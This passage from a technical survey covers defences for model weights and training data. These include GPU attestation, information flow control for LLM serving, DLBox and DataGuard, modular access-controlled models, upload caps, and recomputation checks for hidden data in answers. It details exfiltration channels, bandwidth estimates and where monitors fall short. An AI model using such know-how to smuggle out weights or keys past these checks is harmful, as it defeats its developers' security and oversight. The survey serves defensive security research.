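Lindenmeier and colleagues considered combining these steps into a single hash, as KingsGuard does. They found that calculating it on the graphics processor was too slow, and noted that listing the valid hashes for every possible input can be infeasible. They suggest adding a dedicated hashing circuit to future chips, but this would help only with the speed.

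An attacker can also leave every kernel intact and make the main processor launch the wrong one. WarpGuard therefore has a list of permitted kernels and thread counts for each place in the program that launches a kernel. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of a robot that uses several neural networks. An attacker could replace the robot's obstacle detector with another of the robot's networks, one that usually reports a clear path.

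The design covers five kinds of attack:

- hijacking the program on the main processor
- hijacking a GPU kernel
- altering a kernel before launch
- launching a different genuine kernel
- changing the number of threads.

The prototype detected the hijacked kernel, but it does not check paths on the main processor, and a person has to compare the recorded launches with the permitted ones. Lindenmeier and colleagues argue that the design would detect the last three kinds of attack, but did not test this. The prototype also identifies kernels with a fast hash function not designed to resist deliberate forgery.

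Recording every block of instructions made eight image-processing networks run 15.5 to 120 times slower on a small NVIDIA board for robots and other devices. Recording only the start of each function made them 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. In other tests, most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, so hardware support could greatly reduce it.

WarpGuard reports violations to the verifier but does not track secrets or block releases, so a report may come too late to stop a leak. An attacker who controls a kernel might erase its records before the verifier receives them, because they are first stored in GPU memory. Lindenmeier and colleagues trust the operating system and NVIDIA's software, and exclude most data-only attacks.

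The attack on Alice and Bob would probably get past WarpGuard's checks on kernels and launches, because the server runs the right kernels with the right number of threads and only the table of memory blocks is wrong. GIFT would stop that attack but could miss a hijack inside a registered kernel. Using both would cover more attacks, though WarpGuard is currently too slow for a large language model service.

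### Whose secrets these systems protect

| System | Secret | Kept from | What decides release |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CONFLLVM* classifier | Weights and the user's image | The cloud operator and anyone who exploits the untrusted code | A trusted routine that can report only one of ten classes |
| GPU taint tracker (Hayes and colleagues) | Data that the user marks | Other programs and GPU malware | No approved releases; it raises an alert or passes on the taint |
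| GIFT (Shi and colleagues) | Each user's prompts and answers | Other users and a hijacked serving program | The owner's label, which selects the encryption key |
| GIFT-CC (Shi and colleagues) | Each user's prompts and answers | The same parties and the cloud operator | The owner's label, which selects the encryption key |
| PAGURUS (Piccolboni and colleagues) | Data that the processor's policy marks | Attackers who exploit an application | The processor's policy; the shell only checks and adds tags |
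| Dolma (ElAtali and colleagues) | Each user's data | Other users and all software on the server | The user's tag, which selects the encryption key |
| WarpGuard (Lindenmeier and colleagues) | None | – | It does not control releases |

GIFT and Dolma can release any amount of a user's data as long as they encrypt it for that user. This works well for prompts and answers, which the recipient is entitled to see, but not for weights, because the recipient may be trying to steal the model. The *CONFLLVM* classifier comes closest to solving this problem by restricting what an answer can look like.

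GIFT could use a similar restriction. The monitor could block the release of anything labelled as a parameter and keep all intermediate results on the graphics processor, so that only finished tokens could leave. A hijacked serving program would then have to encode the weights in tokens, which would be much slower than copying rows of a matrix. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that the extra checks would add little overhead, but nobody seems to have built such a version.

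## Prototypes that restrict what training data can put into released weights

Suppose a start-up wants to train a cancer-detection model on a hospital's scans, but the hospital doesn't want to hand them over and the start-up doesn't want to reveal its training code. They could run the training in an enclave, where neither the start-up nor the cloud operator can read the scans. But the start-up takes the finished model away, so the weights are the approved release.

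Taint tracking cannot determine what the weights are allowed to contain, because every weight depends on the scans. Attestation cannot determine this either, unless somebody can specify what acceptable training code looks like. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists as an open question what an attestation could guarantee to a person who contributes a training record.

Researchers have tried to restrict how the code trains the model, to limit how much any one record can affect the trained model, and to keep each owner's data in its own part of the model.

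### Rules for honest training

Hur, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *DLBOX*, assume that the developer may write any training code at all. The finished model is then

θ = f(x₁, …, x_N),

where the x's are the training samples and f is the developer's program. Nothing forces f to train anything. It could return one of the scans in place of the weights, or use each bit of the "weights" to record whether a particular scan is in the dataset.

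Other attacks produce a working model. The developer can add a training term that pulls the weights towards the values of chosen images, so the model both classifies well and stores the images. The developer can also compare the weights before and after an update on a single image, and reconstruct the image from the difference. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that samples hidden in weights can survive model compression, and that most participants in a user study did not notice or question the malicious training code.

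Hur and colleagues argue that no rule can prevent every leak, because a model that has learned anything useful from the data contains information about it. They therefore aim only to allow ordinary training and nothing else. Ordinary training looks for patterns that many samples share, so it has no reason to single out one of them. DLBox turns this observation into three rules:

- **Preparation:** every sample goes through the same operations, such as flipping or rescaling.
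- **Gradients:** the program measures the model's error in the same way for every sample, and calculates from it how each weight should change (the gradient).
- **Updates:** only these gradients change the weights, and every sample contributes.

To enforce the rules, DLBox splits training into two processes. The developer's code runs in one, and the data stays in the other, inside a virtual machine that AMD's enclave hardware protects. That code holds only references to the data. If it requests a rescaled scan, a trusted library in the protected process does the calculation and returns only a new reference.

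DLBox also keeps a running hash of what has happened to each sample:

h_new = hash(h_old, hash(operation, arguments)).

If the developer rescales two scans with the same settings, their hashes match, but if the developer then multiplies one by 1,000, its hash changes and DLBox will not release the model. KingsGuard's control-flow hash would not detect this change, just as it does not detect other data-only attacks.

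Before training starts, DLBox checks that all the hashes match and that each sample appears exactly once. It also analyses the code that measures the error to confirm that it uses only the sample it receives. If these checks pass, DLBox trains the model and exports it. This is a form of taint tracking in which the taint is the data's history, and only approved training removes it.

The developer has to use standard PyTorch templates. Some legitimate techniques also break the rules: showing the model rare cases more often violates the one on updates, and blending two images into one violates the one on preparation. Hur and colleagues suggest relaxing the rules, for instance by requiring equal treatment only within each class of images.

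### What the leakage figures measure

To test DLBox, the researchers counted how many training images an attacker could recover from one exported model. A recovered image counted if it was similar enough to the original, pixel by pixel, and a stronger classifier gave it the right label. They compared DLBox with three simpler defences, each adding a check to the one before. The datasets were CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals), UTKFace (faces) and a set of chest X-rays.

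| Check before the model leaves | Most damaging attack left | CIFAR-10 | UTKFace | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Copy the data | 60,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| The file has the format of a model | Write the data into the weights | 17,060 | 5,685 | 1,853 |
| The model is also accurate | Hide the data in a working model | 2,470 | 113 | 53 |
| The developer does not deliberately store data | Reconstruct images from gradients | 3.32 | 2.12 | 1 |
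| DLBox's rules | Reconstruct images from the finished model | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The upper rows show that the obvious checks do little to prevent leaks. A hospital that tested only the model's accuracy could still leak 53 X-rays with every copy of the model.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Model inversion, the attack that remains possible under DLBox, recovered almost nothing even without a defence. Hur and colleagues entered zero for the other attacks because DLBox's rules forbid them, so the table doesn't show whether a disguised version could get past those rules. The measure also counts only whole images, so it would not detect a model that reveals whether a certain patient was in the dataset.

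DLBox increased training time by 4% on average for image models. The worst case was 38%, for a very simple network trained on the X-rays. For language models of up to 1.3 GB, the average was about 2%, because most of the computation runs on the graphics processor while DLBox's checks run on the main processor. The researchers used an ordinary graphics processor and assumed it was trustworthy. They expect the design to work unchanged with one that has enclave features, but the overhead figures do not include any slowdown from those features.

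Hur and colleagues concede that model inversion might succeed for an attacker who has similar data from elsewhere. They also describe an attack that satisfies all three rules. An attacker who already knows part of a scan writes a filter that keeps scans with the known features and sets all others to zero. Every scan goes through the same filter, so the hashes match, and every scan formally contributes to the update. But the update depends on only one scan, and the attacker may be able to reconstruct the rest of it.

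The researchers consider this a limited problem because it affects only samples that are already partly known, but the rules seem to expose other samples too. An attacker could guess at filters, such as one that keeps only scans in which a certain pixel has a certain brightness, and some of these would match a single scan by chance. DLBox applies its rules to each training run separately, so a developer who can do many runs can make many guesses. The hospital could limit the number of models it releases, but the rules include no way to work out a safe number.

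*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes an append-only, cryptographically secured record of a training run. A verifier with access to the training data can use the record to check whether the developer trained on a given sample. This could expose a developer who used undeclared data, but it does not limit what the weights reveal about the declared data.

### A limit on each record's influence

Differential privacy is a property of the result, not of the steps that led to it. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

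P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible. If training without a patient's scan has a 10% chance of producing a model with some feature, then training with the scan has at most an 11.05% chance, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. Someone who finds the feature therefore learns very little about whether the scan was used. This holds whatever else they know about the patient, so the attacker with partial knowledge, who defeats DLBox's rules, gains no advantage. It also holds for anything later computed from the model.

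Developers usually achieve differential privacy by clipping each gradient and adding noise. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The program then adds a random number to each entry.

Every round of training reveals a little more, so the data owner limits the total with a privacy budget. Suppose the hospital allows a total ε of 2 and a total δ of 0.00001, and each round uses 0.1 of the ε and 0.0000001 of the δ. After 20 rounds, training on these scans has to stop because the ε budget is gone, although only a fifth of the δ budget has been used. Since e² is about 7.4, any result is then at most 7.4 times as likely with a given patient's scan as without it, apart from the small allowance for δ.

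The noise has to be large. A standard formula for its size, for the case where the program clips a whole batch of samples at once, is

σ = 2C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With C = 1 and the privacy loss per round given above, σ is about 114, while the entire gradient has a length of at most 1. The noise added to one hospital's update would hide everything the model could learn from that hospital's scans. The developer would have to average updates from a great many hospitals, so that most of the noise cancels out, or persuade the hospitals to accept a larger ε.

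### Marking what is safe instead of what is secret

*DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) proposes hardware that forces a training program to follow these steps. The setting is federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own machine and sends only gradients to a central server. The developer owns the server and wrote the program that runs in the hospital. That program could send the scans themselves or add too little noise. An honest mistake would also be hard to spot, because a small error in clipping or rounding can break the guarantee without making the model noticeably worse.

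DataGuard reverses the usual labels by treating everything the accelerator computes as secret and tagging only data that has been through its noise unit. The hardware doesn't have to look up a tag for most of the data it loads, and one byte of tag covers 512 bytes of data. Unlike on KingsGuard, losing a tag doesn't leak data, because untagged data cannot leave.

The process works as follows:

1. A trusted program on the hospital's machine sets the clipping threshold and generates the noise.
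2. The developer's program computes whatever it likes on the accelerator.
3. It passes the result through a special instruction that adds the noise. The same instruction keeps a running total of the squares of the original values.
4. A second instruction takes the square root of the total and compares it with the threshold. It also adds one to a counter of rounds.
5. When the developer's program tries to send data out, the trusted program checks the tag, the outcome of the comparison and the remaining budget.

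With a threshold of 1, the values 0.6 and 0.8 pass because their squares add up to 1. The unclipped values 3 and 4 fail, so the hospital's machine will not send them.

A malicious program could put a raw scan through the noise unit instead of a gradient. But it would first have to shrink the scan to a length of 1, and the scan would then get the same heavy noise as any gradient. Sanjaya and colleagues can prove their guarantee without knowing what the program computes, because two results of length at most C differ by at most 2C, and the noise is large enough to hide that difference. DataGuard also blocks the release of data after a program has branched on untagged data, which closes the most obvious implicit flow.

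Hur and colleagues rejected differential privacy for DLBox, partly because it makes models less accurate and partly because nobody could yet enforce it on arbitrary training code. DataGuard solves the second problem, at least on one kind of chip. KingsGuard could not solve it simply by approving a path through a noise routine, because the hash would show that the routine had run but not how much noise it had added. The hash also would not show how many rounds had passed, because it restarts at each exit.

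An extended version of DataGuard clips the gradient of each record separately and makes the program train on a random sample of the records each round. Since any given record might not be in the sample, each round reveals less about it, and the total privacy loss over T rounds falls from Tε to roughly qε√T, where q is the chance of picking a record. For 100 rounds with ε = 0.1 and one record in ten sampled, the loss falls from 10 to about 0.1. This calculation holds only if the hardware prevents the program from keeping intermediate results from earlier samples.

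The costs come from simulations of four accelerators, running eight image networks and two small language models:

| | Basic version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Average slowdown, by accelerator | 0.09% to 0.20% | 0.31% to 0.55% |
| Extra chip area | about 0.01% | about 0.05% |
| Extra power | 0.07% | 0.1% |

These figures measure only the overhead of enforcement. They exclude the time taken to clip gradients and add noise, because the machines in the comparison already did both. They also exclude any loss of accuracy.

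The hospital has to trust its own processor, operating system and accelerator. This is reasonable for a machine it owns, but on a rented machine the trusted program would need its own enclave. DataGuard doesn't track anything the main processor computes. It also doesn't work on graphics processors, because it cannot follow data through their caches, so it can't currently be used for most large models.

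### A separate module for each set of data

A company may want to train a coding assistant on all its repositories, although each engineer is allowed to read only some of them. Adding noise would protect every repository from every engineer, including those allowed to read it. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) instead keep each repository's influence in a separate part of the model.

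They adapt noninterference to this problem. Let *a* be the list of data domains that a user may access, and let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical in those domains but may differ in all others. The model satisfies noninterference if

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

for every question x. Both sides are probability distributions over answers, so not even the likelihood of an answer may depend on forbidden data. A trained model can meet this standard because the only secrets are the domains that this user may not see, not all of its weights.

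Tiwari and colleagues started with GPT-2, a language model trained on public text, and froze its weights. For each domain they trained a separate add-on module with 14 million weights, compared with 117 million in GPT-2. When a user asks a question, a selection routine finds the three most relevant modules among those the user may access, and the model combines their predictions.

The selection routine can leak as well. In most modular models, the routine learns from all the training data, so its choice of modules could reveal something about a forbidden domain. Tiwari and colleagues' routines compare the question only with summaries of the permitted domains. However, their fastest routine still seems to allow a small leak. It sorts all the domains into groups in advance, so a forbidden domain can affect which permitted ones are grouped together, and therefore which modules answer. A slower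 routine avoids this by comparing the question with each permitted domain separately.

The researchers tested the model on text from 50 Reddit forums, treating each forum as a domain. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the text. Perplexity was 11.5% lower with access to one module than with public data alone, and 38% lower with access to all 50. A model trained on all the data without separation reduced it by 48%. On 79 code repositories, full access reduced perplexity by 44% to 62%, depending on the programming language, compared with roughly 75% without separation.

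Answers took at most 1.9% longer, though only because the three modules ran at the same time on three graphics processors. Merging the modules into one before answering would avoid the extra hardware, but it reduced perplexity on the Reddit text by only 29%.

Tiwari and colleagues also compare their method with differential privacy. They cite studies in which fine-tuning GPT-2 with an ε of 8 reduced accuracy by 1% to 40%. That guarantee is weak for such a loss of accuracy, since e⁸ is almost 3,000. It also covers only one record at a time, whereas a domain can contain hundreds of thousands of related records. But Tiwari and colleagues accept that differential privacy would suit a service with millions of users who need protection from each other, because training a module for every user would be too expensive.

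For released weights, the separation holds only if the owner deletes the forbidden modules from the file, because anyone with the file can switch on a module that the software has only disabled.

### Modular models since 2024

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built *FlexOlmo*, a much larger model along these lines, with 37 billion weights. Each data owner takes a frozen public model, trains a module beside it on their own machines, and hands over only the module. An owner who later withdraws can have the module deleted, which removes all influence of their data. Adding seven modules to the public model raised the average score across 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4.

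A module still leaks training data to anyone allowed to use it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues prompted their models with the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data. The combined model reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, and a model trained only on that data reproduced 1.6%. A public model that was not trained on the data reproduced 0.1%, probably because some openings have only one natural continuation. The researchers advise owners of sensitive data to train their modules with differential privacy.

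A developer may similarly want to offer a model with dangerous knowledge, such as virology, to approved laboratories and withhold that knowledge from everyone else. The safest method is to train a separate model for each group without the data it should not learn from, but this multiplies the cost. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, train one model with a removable module for each restricted subject. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as leaving out the data, and five versions of the model together cost as much to train as one.

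The method does not provide noninterference, because the shared part of the model also learns from restricted data. In the main experiment, about half of the restricted batches updated it. In exchange, the method tolerates mistakes in sorting the data. When half the training data had no labels, removing the modules left the model as good at restricted subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. When only the labelled data was left out of training instead, the figure was 85%. Roland and colleagues have not tested the method on the largest models, or on models further trained to follow instructions.

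Huang and Singh (2026) point out in *Policy-Masked Private Experts* that switching off a module does not prove that the rest of the model lacks the same knowledge. They added private modules to a 30-billion-weight model and tried to trick it into using them, for example with prompts that imitated an administrator. In 96 cases where the model should have refused access, no private module ran. On one set of tool-use tasks, the private modules raised the success rate from 50.7% to 72.0%. On another, the rate was 14.4% with them and 15.0% without, so denying access there withheld no measurable benefit.

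Some recent systems use small adapters in place of full modules. *PermDoRA* (2026) trains one adapter per domain and merges those that a person's role allows. The system in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) uses an adapter only if the request contains the right key. The key determines which adapter the system uses but not what that adapter has learned. The researchers have not yet studied attackers who adapt their prompts over several turns.

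*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues instead that training an adapter for each permission takes too many resources. Its method steers the model's internal calculations towards permitted subjects as the model answers. This might keep secrets out of answers, but it would not protect released weights, since the recipient could leave out the steering.

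### Which guarantee fits which leak

| | Hur and colleagues (DLBox) | Sanjaya and colleagues (DataGuard) | Tiwari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of guarantee | A rule about procedure | A numerical bound on influence | Separation by architecture |
| What it promises | The developer's code treated every sample alike | No single record changes the odds of any result by more than a set amount | Forbidden domains have no effect on the answer |
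| What can still leak | Anything that ordinary training memorises, and samples that a filter can single out | A limited amount about each record, and patterns that many records share | Anything in the permitted domains |
| What the data owner trusts | The enclave, the graphics processor, DLBox and PyTorch | Its own machine and the accelerator | Whoever sorts the data, trains the modules and enforces the access list |
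| Largest test | Language models of up to 1.3 GB | Small language models, in simulation | Small language models; 37 billion weights in FlexOlmo |

Separation by architecture would not stop the hospital's data from leaking to the start-up. The start-up is paying for a model that has learned from the hospital's scans, so it would receive the hospital's module. Separation would help if the start-up later sold a version of the model to someone with no right to the hospital's data.

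The other two guarantees both apply, and they differ most for unusual patients. If only one scan shows a rare tumour, DLBox's rules let the model learn to recognise the tumour, but they also let it memorise the scan. A strict privacy budget prevents both, because anything the model learned about the tumour would depend on that one scan. The conflict between learning and privacy mostly disappears for a common tumour, because the model can learn the pattern from a thousand scans without depending much on any one of them.

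The hospital could ask for an enclave that keeps the developer's code away from the scans, as DLBox does, and releases only weights whose updates have been through a noise unit like DataGuard's. The budget would limit how much the start-up could gain by guessing at filters, and the enclave would remove the need to trust the cloud operator's software. None of these prototypes combines these two protections, and DataGuard would first need a version for graphics processors.

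## How many bits an approved output can carry

KingsGuard's hash shows that data left by an approved path but not how much data left, because the hash counts each loop only once. A limit on the amount would address this, and there is a simple upper bound on how much any output can reveal.

An output with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits about a secret. This maximum is called the output's leakage capacity in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security. If the output is always the same, N is 1 and the capacity is zero, which amounts to noninterference. A yes-or-no answer has a capacity of 1 bit, and the label from the ten-class classifier about 3.3 bits. In terms of guessing, the bound means that seeing the output makes an attacker at most N times as likely to guess the secret on the first try.

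The capacities of successive outputs add up. Two ten-class labels have 100 possible combinations, so together they carry at most 6.6 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most 17.6 bits, so a 500-token answer carries at most 8,800 bits, or about 1.1 kilobytes.

A working model's answers normally reveal much less about its weights than the maximum. But an attacker who controls the serving program could get closer to it by hiding data in ordinary text. The bound holds whatever method the attacker uses.

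### Why weights are easier to protect than keys

Take a model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 2 terabytes in total. At full capacity, sending them out takes

10¹² × 16 / 17.6 ≈ 0.9 × 10¹² tokens.

A service that produces a million tokens a second would need about ten and a half days to complete the theft, and no user would get a real answer during that time. If the attacker used only one token in a hundred to avoid notice, it would take almost three years. A 256-bit encryption key fits in 15 tokens, so no practical limit on volume can protect it.

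| What the attacker wants | Size | Tokens at full capacity | Time at a million tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2 TB | 0.9 trillion | 10.5 days |
| The weights, compressed 16 times | 125 GB | 57 billion | 16 hours |
| A small adapter | 100 MB | 45 million | 45 seconds |
| A 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 15 | Less than a millisecond |

The second row uses a figure from Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, which found that attackers could compress a language model's weights by a factor of up to 16 with little loss. Attackers can compress the weights more than a company that has to run the model quickly, because the stolen file only has to be small during the transfer. Brown and Mazeika estimated that this compression could cut the time for a theft from months to days.

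The attacker may also need only part of the weights. If a company has customised a public model with a private adapter, only the adapter is secret, and it is thousands of times smaller than a large model.

An owner who cares only about protecting the weights still needs to protect the keys. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of a model and then needs to steal only the key. An enclave on a rented machine has the same weakness, because the weights arrive encrypted and the cloud operator can keep a copy. 15 tokens from a hijacked enclave would then be enough to leak the key. A volume limit therefore protects the weights only if the serving program can't reach the key, for example because a separate hardware unit holds it, as in BliMe.

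### Limiting what leaves the data centre

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed capping the total data that a developer's inference servers can send out. Model weights, unlike emails and source code, are too large to leave unnoticed in normal traffic. So with a low enough cap, an attacker who had taken over every server still could not get the weights out over the network.

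The cap can't be lower than the amount of data that customers need, so the proposal depends on how a model's total output compares with its size. Greenblatt expected the two to be fairly close for a developer's best model, because a company that spent far more on running a model than on training it would usually do better to train a stronger one. Greenblatt accepted that this argument is weaker for small, cheap models, which developers design to produce huge amounts of text. Prompts don't count towards the cap because they are inputs, and neither do reasoning steps or rejected drafts that stay inside.

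Compression would let the developer lower the cap further. In Greenblatt's design, an inner data centre holds the valuable model and an outer one holds a weaker model that the developer could afford to lose. An answer passes between them as follows:

1. The outer data centre receives a prompt, gives it a number and passes it inwards.
2. The valuable model writes an answer.
3. The inner data centre compresses the answer, using the weaker model's predictions, and sends it out with the prompt's number.
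4. The outer data centre uses its own copy of the weaker model to restore the text, and sends it to the user.

The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses about −log₂ *p* bits for a token to which the weaker model gave probability *p*. A token with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.014 bits. Only the tokens in the valuable model's output that the weaker model rated as unlikely take many bits.

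Greenblatt illustrated the idea with a guess about a future GPT-6, whose weights would take up 100 TB. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth, it would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. These would take up 10 TB if compressed to 0.1 bits per token, and 100 TB, as much as the weights, at 1 bit per token. In a small experiment that accompanied the proposal, compression got below 1 bit per token but seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures.

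More recent estimates are less favourable. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Rinberg assumes that a frontier model's weights take up about 1 TB and that a large provider sends out about 1 TB of text a day. A reader commenting on the post estimates 1 to 10 TB for each, counting traffic per data centre. On these figures, normal service sends out as much data every day or so as the weights contain. A cap that allows normal service would then delay a theft by a known minimum time but not prevent it.

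That delay still gives the developer time to detect the attack and respond. The attacker would also struggle to use the whole allowance, since customers would notice if their answers stopped. However, the cap has to leave room for busy periods, and an attacker could use the spare capacity at quiet times. Greenblatt suggests making slow theft harder by regularly reordering the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied on different days no longer fit together.

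Greenblatt gave the proposal a 25% chance of stopping all theft short of a physical break-in at fairly low cost, and a 60% chance of being at least a useful layer of defence. In either case, an intruder could still use the model inside the data centre without stealing it, or carry the weights out on a storage device.

### Making legitimate answers smaller

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far a language model's answers can be compressed. On a large set of real chatbot conversations, arithmetic coding with a general-purpose model reduced the answers to 18% of their original size. Adding an adapter trained on the right topic halved this to 9%, a little under 1.5 bits per token. Choosing the adapter from the prompt alone gave 10%.

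Users rarely need an exact wording, so the model can also shorten its answer before compressing it. On maths and programming problems, asking for a brief rewrite reduced the size to between 3% and 4%. Choosing the most compressible version did not noticeably reduce accuracy on these problems, but the researchers did not test whether the explanations became less clear.

Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model outside the protected area attempts the problem, generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revises it using the answers. The large model inside can run an identical copy of the small one to get the same questions, so only its ten answers have to cross the boundary.

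Of the problems that the small model failed and a larger one solved, the method fixed 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Much of the improvement came from the small model checking its own work, since it did nearly as well on most of the easier tests when it answered its own questions. The method fails when the small model asks about the wrong things. On some programming problems, it asked about optional features while its code had a bug elsewhere.

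Rinberg's estimates of the minimum time for a theft, rounded down, show how compression affects security. They assume that the developer lowers the cap on outgoing data to match the compressed traffic. The large model has 1 TB of weights and sends out 1 TB of text a day before compression. The adapter takes up 100 MB on a system that sends out 1 GB a day.

| How answers leave | Share of original size | Time to steal the large model | Time to steal the adapter |
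|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 100% | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| Compressed with a general model | 18% | 5 days | 12 hours |
| Compressed with topic adapters | 9–10% | 10 days | 1 day |
| Rewritten briefly, then compressed | 3–4% | 20 days | 2 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.4% | 250 days | 25 days |

The last row is hypothetical because it assumes the ten-bit method works for every request. The percentages also come from different kinds of text, so a service with varied traffic would get worse results than those in the lower rows.

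Compressing outputs helps only because it lets the developer lower the cap without cutting off customers. A hijacked server can still fill the narrower channel with weights. The attacker can also compress the weights, which Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) treat as a threat in its own right in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. If an attacker shrinks the weights to a sixteenth of their size, the 20 days in the table become 30 hours.

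The two copies of the weaker model must also compute exactly the same probabilities, which is difficult in practice because graphics processors can give slightly different results from one run to the next. A single mismatch can garble the rest of an answer.

### Hardware rate limits in a draft standard

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes an upload limit. It sets out what an AI developer would need to withstand the most capable state-backed attackers. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest level on a scale that RAND proposed in 2024. The task force that wrote the draft includes security staff from AI companies.

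The draft puts the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated networks, each inside a single building, rather than enclaves in a processor. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each one. Thiergart and colleagues call this a hard cap that holds even if every other protection fails or nobody detects the attack. They also ask for separate accounting of outgoing data and monitoring for hidden messages.

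The draft assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and requires other controls where this isn't true. The assumption is more plausible for SL5 networks than for a public chatbot, because SL5 networks have no outside connections and mainly serve a developer's own research. Developers can reduce the traffic further by removing reasoning steps or combining results before sending them out. Anything too large for the link has to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

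Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the limits, but a rough estimate is possible. To make 2 TB of weights take a year to leak, the developer must limit output to about 63 kilobytes a second. With answers compressed to 1.5 bits per token, that allows about 340,000 tokens a second, enough for a substantial service. If the developer also assumes that an attacker can compress the weights by a factor of 16, the limit falls to about 4 kilobytes, or 21,000 tokens, a second.

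### A byte counter on the approved path

KingsGuard could include a similar limit, though Allaqband and colleagues do not propose one and the following design is an inference. The processor would keep a running total of the bytes that leave by each approved path, and would release data only if the hash was in the approved set and the total was still below a limit.

A processor-enforced limit on how many bytes the release routine can write per visit to the enclave would stop the attack in which an intruder changes the stored length of an answer. With a limit of 4,096 bytes, the processor would block the routine's 513th eight-byte store. A path that only sends a public value to set up a session key could have a much lower limit, perhaps 32 bytes.

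An attacker could still make many visits, so the processor would need a second total that carries over between visits. A server that sends a million full-length answers a day releases about 4.1 GB daily. At that rate, an attacker would need around 16 months to extract 2 TB of weights, or one month if they compressed the weights by a factor of 16.

The counter would need protection from the operating system, which is hostile in KingsGuard's threat model and must not be able to reset the total by restarting the enclave or the machine. The counter should include untainted data, because the published rules let a hijacked program remove taints. It would also have to cover every machine that holds the model. If a hundred servers each had their own limit of 4.1 GB a day, an attacker who controlled them all could copy a different piece from each and collect the full 2 TB in five days.

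If a graphics processor does the multiplications, the weights have to cross from the enclave to that chip, which would far exceed any sensible byte limit. The counter would then have to go where finished answers leave the machine. In that position, it would closely resemble the SL5 rate limit and wouldn't need taints or hashes. KingsGuard's checks would still help protect small secrets such as keys, which a byte counter can't protect.

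### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

An upload limit counts every outgoing bit as a possible piece of the weights. The scheme by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues instead checks whether the model would have produced a given answer. It is designed to defend against an attacker who fully controls the inference server and can change any answer before it leaves.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, then chooses among them using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same model, prompt and seed, an honest server should produce almost the same text each time, which leaves an attacker little freedom to alter it.

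A separate machine logs each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the model version. A trusted verification server then recomputes a random sample of these records. It can check all the tokens of an answer in one pass because it already has the text, so checking takes several times less compute than generating the answer did. If too many tokens differ from those the model should have produced, the security team investigates.

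The comparison can't require an exact match because honest runs also differ slightly. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the result. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one is chosen. The verifier therefore estimates how likely an honest run with that seed would be to produce each token in an answer, and accepts the token if the estimate is high enough.

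The capacity of a checked answer follows from the same log₂ N rule. If Aₜ is the set of tokens that the verifier would accept at position *t*, the whole answer can carry at most

log₂ |A₁| + log₂ |A₂| + … + log₂ |Aₗ| bits,

where *l* is the number of tokens. A position with only one acceptable token contributes nothing, and one with two contributes 1 bit. In the experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. If each of those had exactly two, the average would be 0.02 bits per token, compared with more than 17 bits without the check.

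The measured bound is looser because the likelihood estimates are imperfect. For one model, the method gave about 0.1% of honestly generated tokens the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a middle category, "suspicious", for tokens that fail the likelihood test but are among the model's top eight choices. A suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits. Only failing tokens outside the top eight count as dangerous.

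The tests covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 real prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the check reduced the capacity to less than 0.5% of the original, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. The ten-day theft of 2 TB would then take almost six years, or about four months if the weights were compressed to a sixteenth of their size. Leaking a 256-bit key would take roughly 2,900 tokens instead of 15, which is still only a few pages of text.

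The paper gives the false-alarm rate for this result as below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but as 10⁻² percent (0.01%) in the list of contributions. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. An honest answer of 500 tokens would set off five alarms on average at 1%, while only about one such answer in twenty would set off any at 0.01%. At either rate, a busy service would have to combine results across many answers before acting on them, and Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues leave the method to each developer.

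The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker has no side channels, and every outgoing answer matches a logged prompt.
- Nobody can alter the logs or tamper with the verification server.
- The attacker can't predict which answers the server will check.
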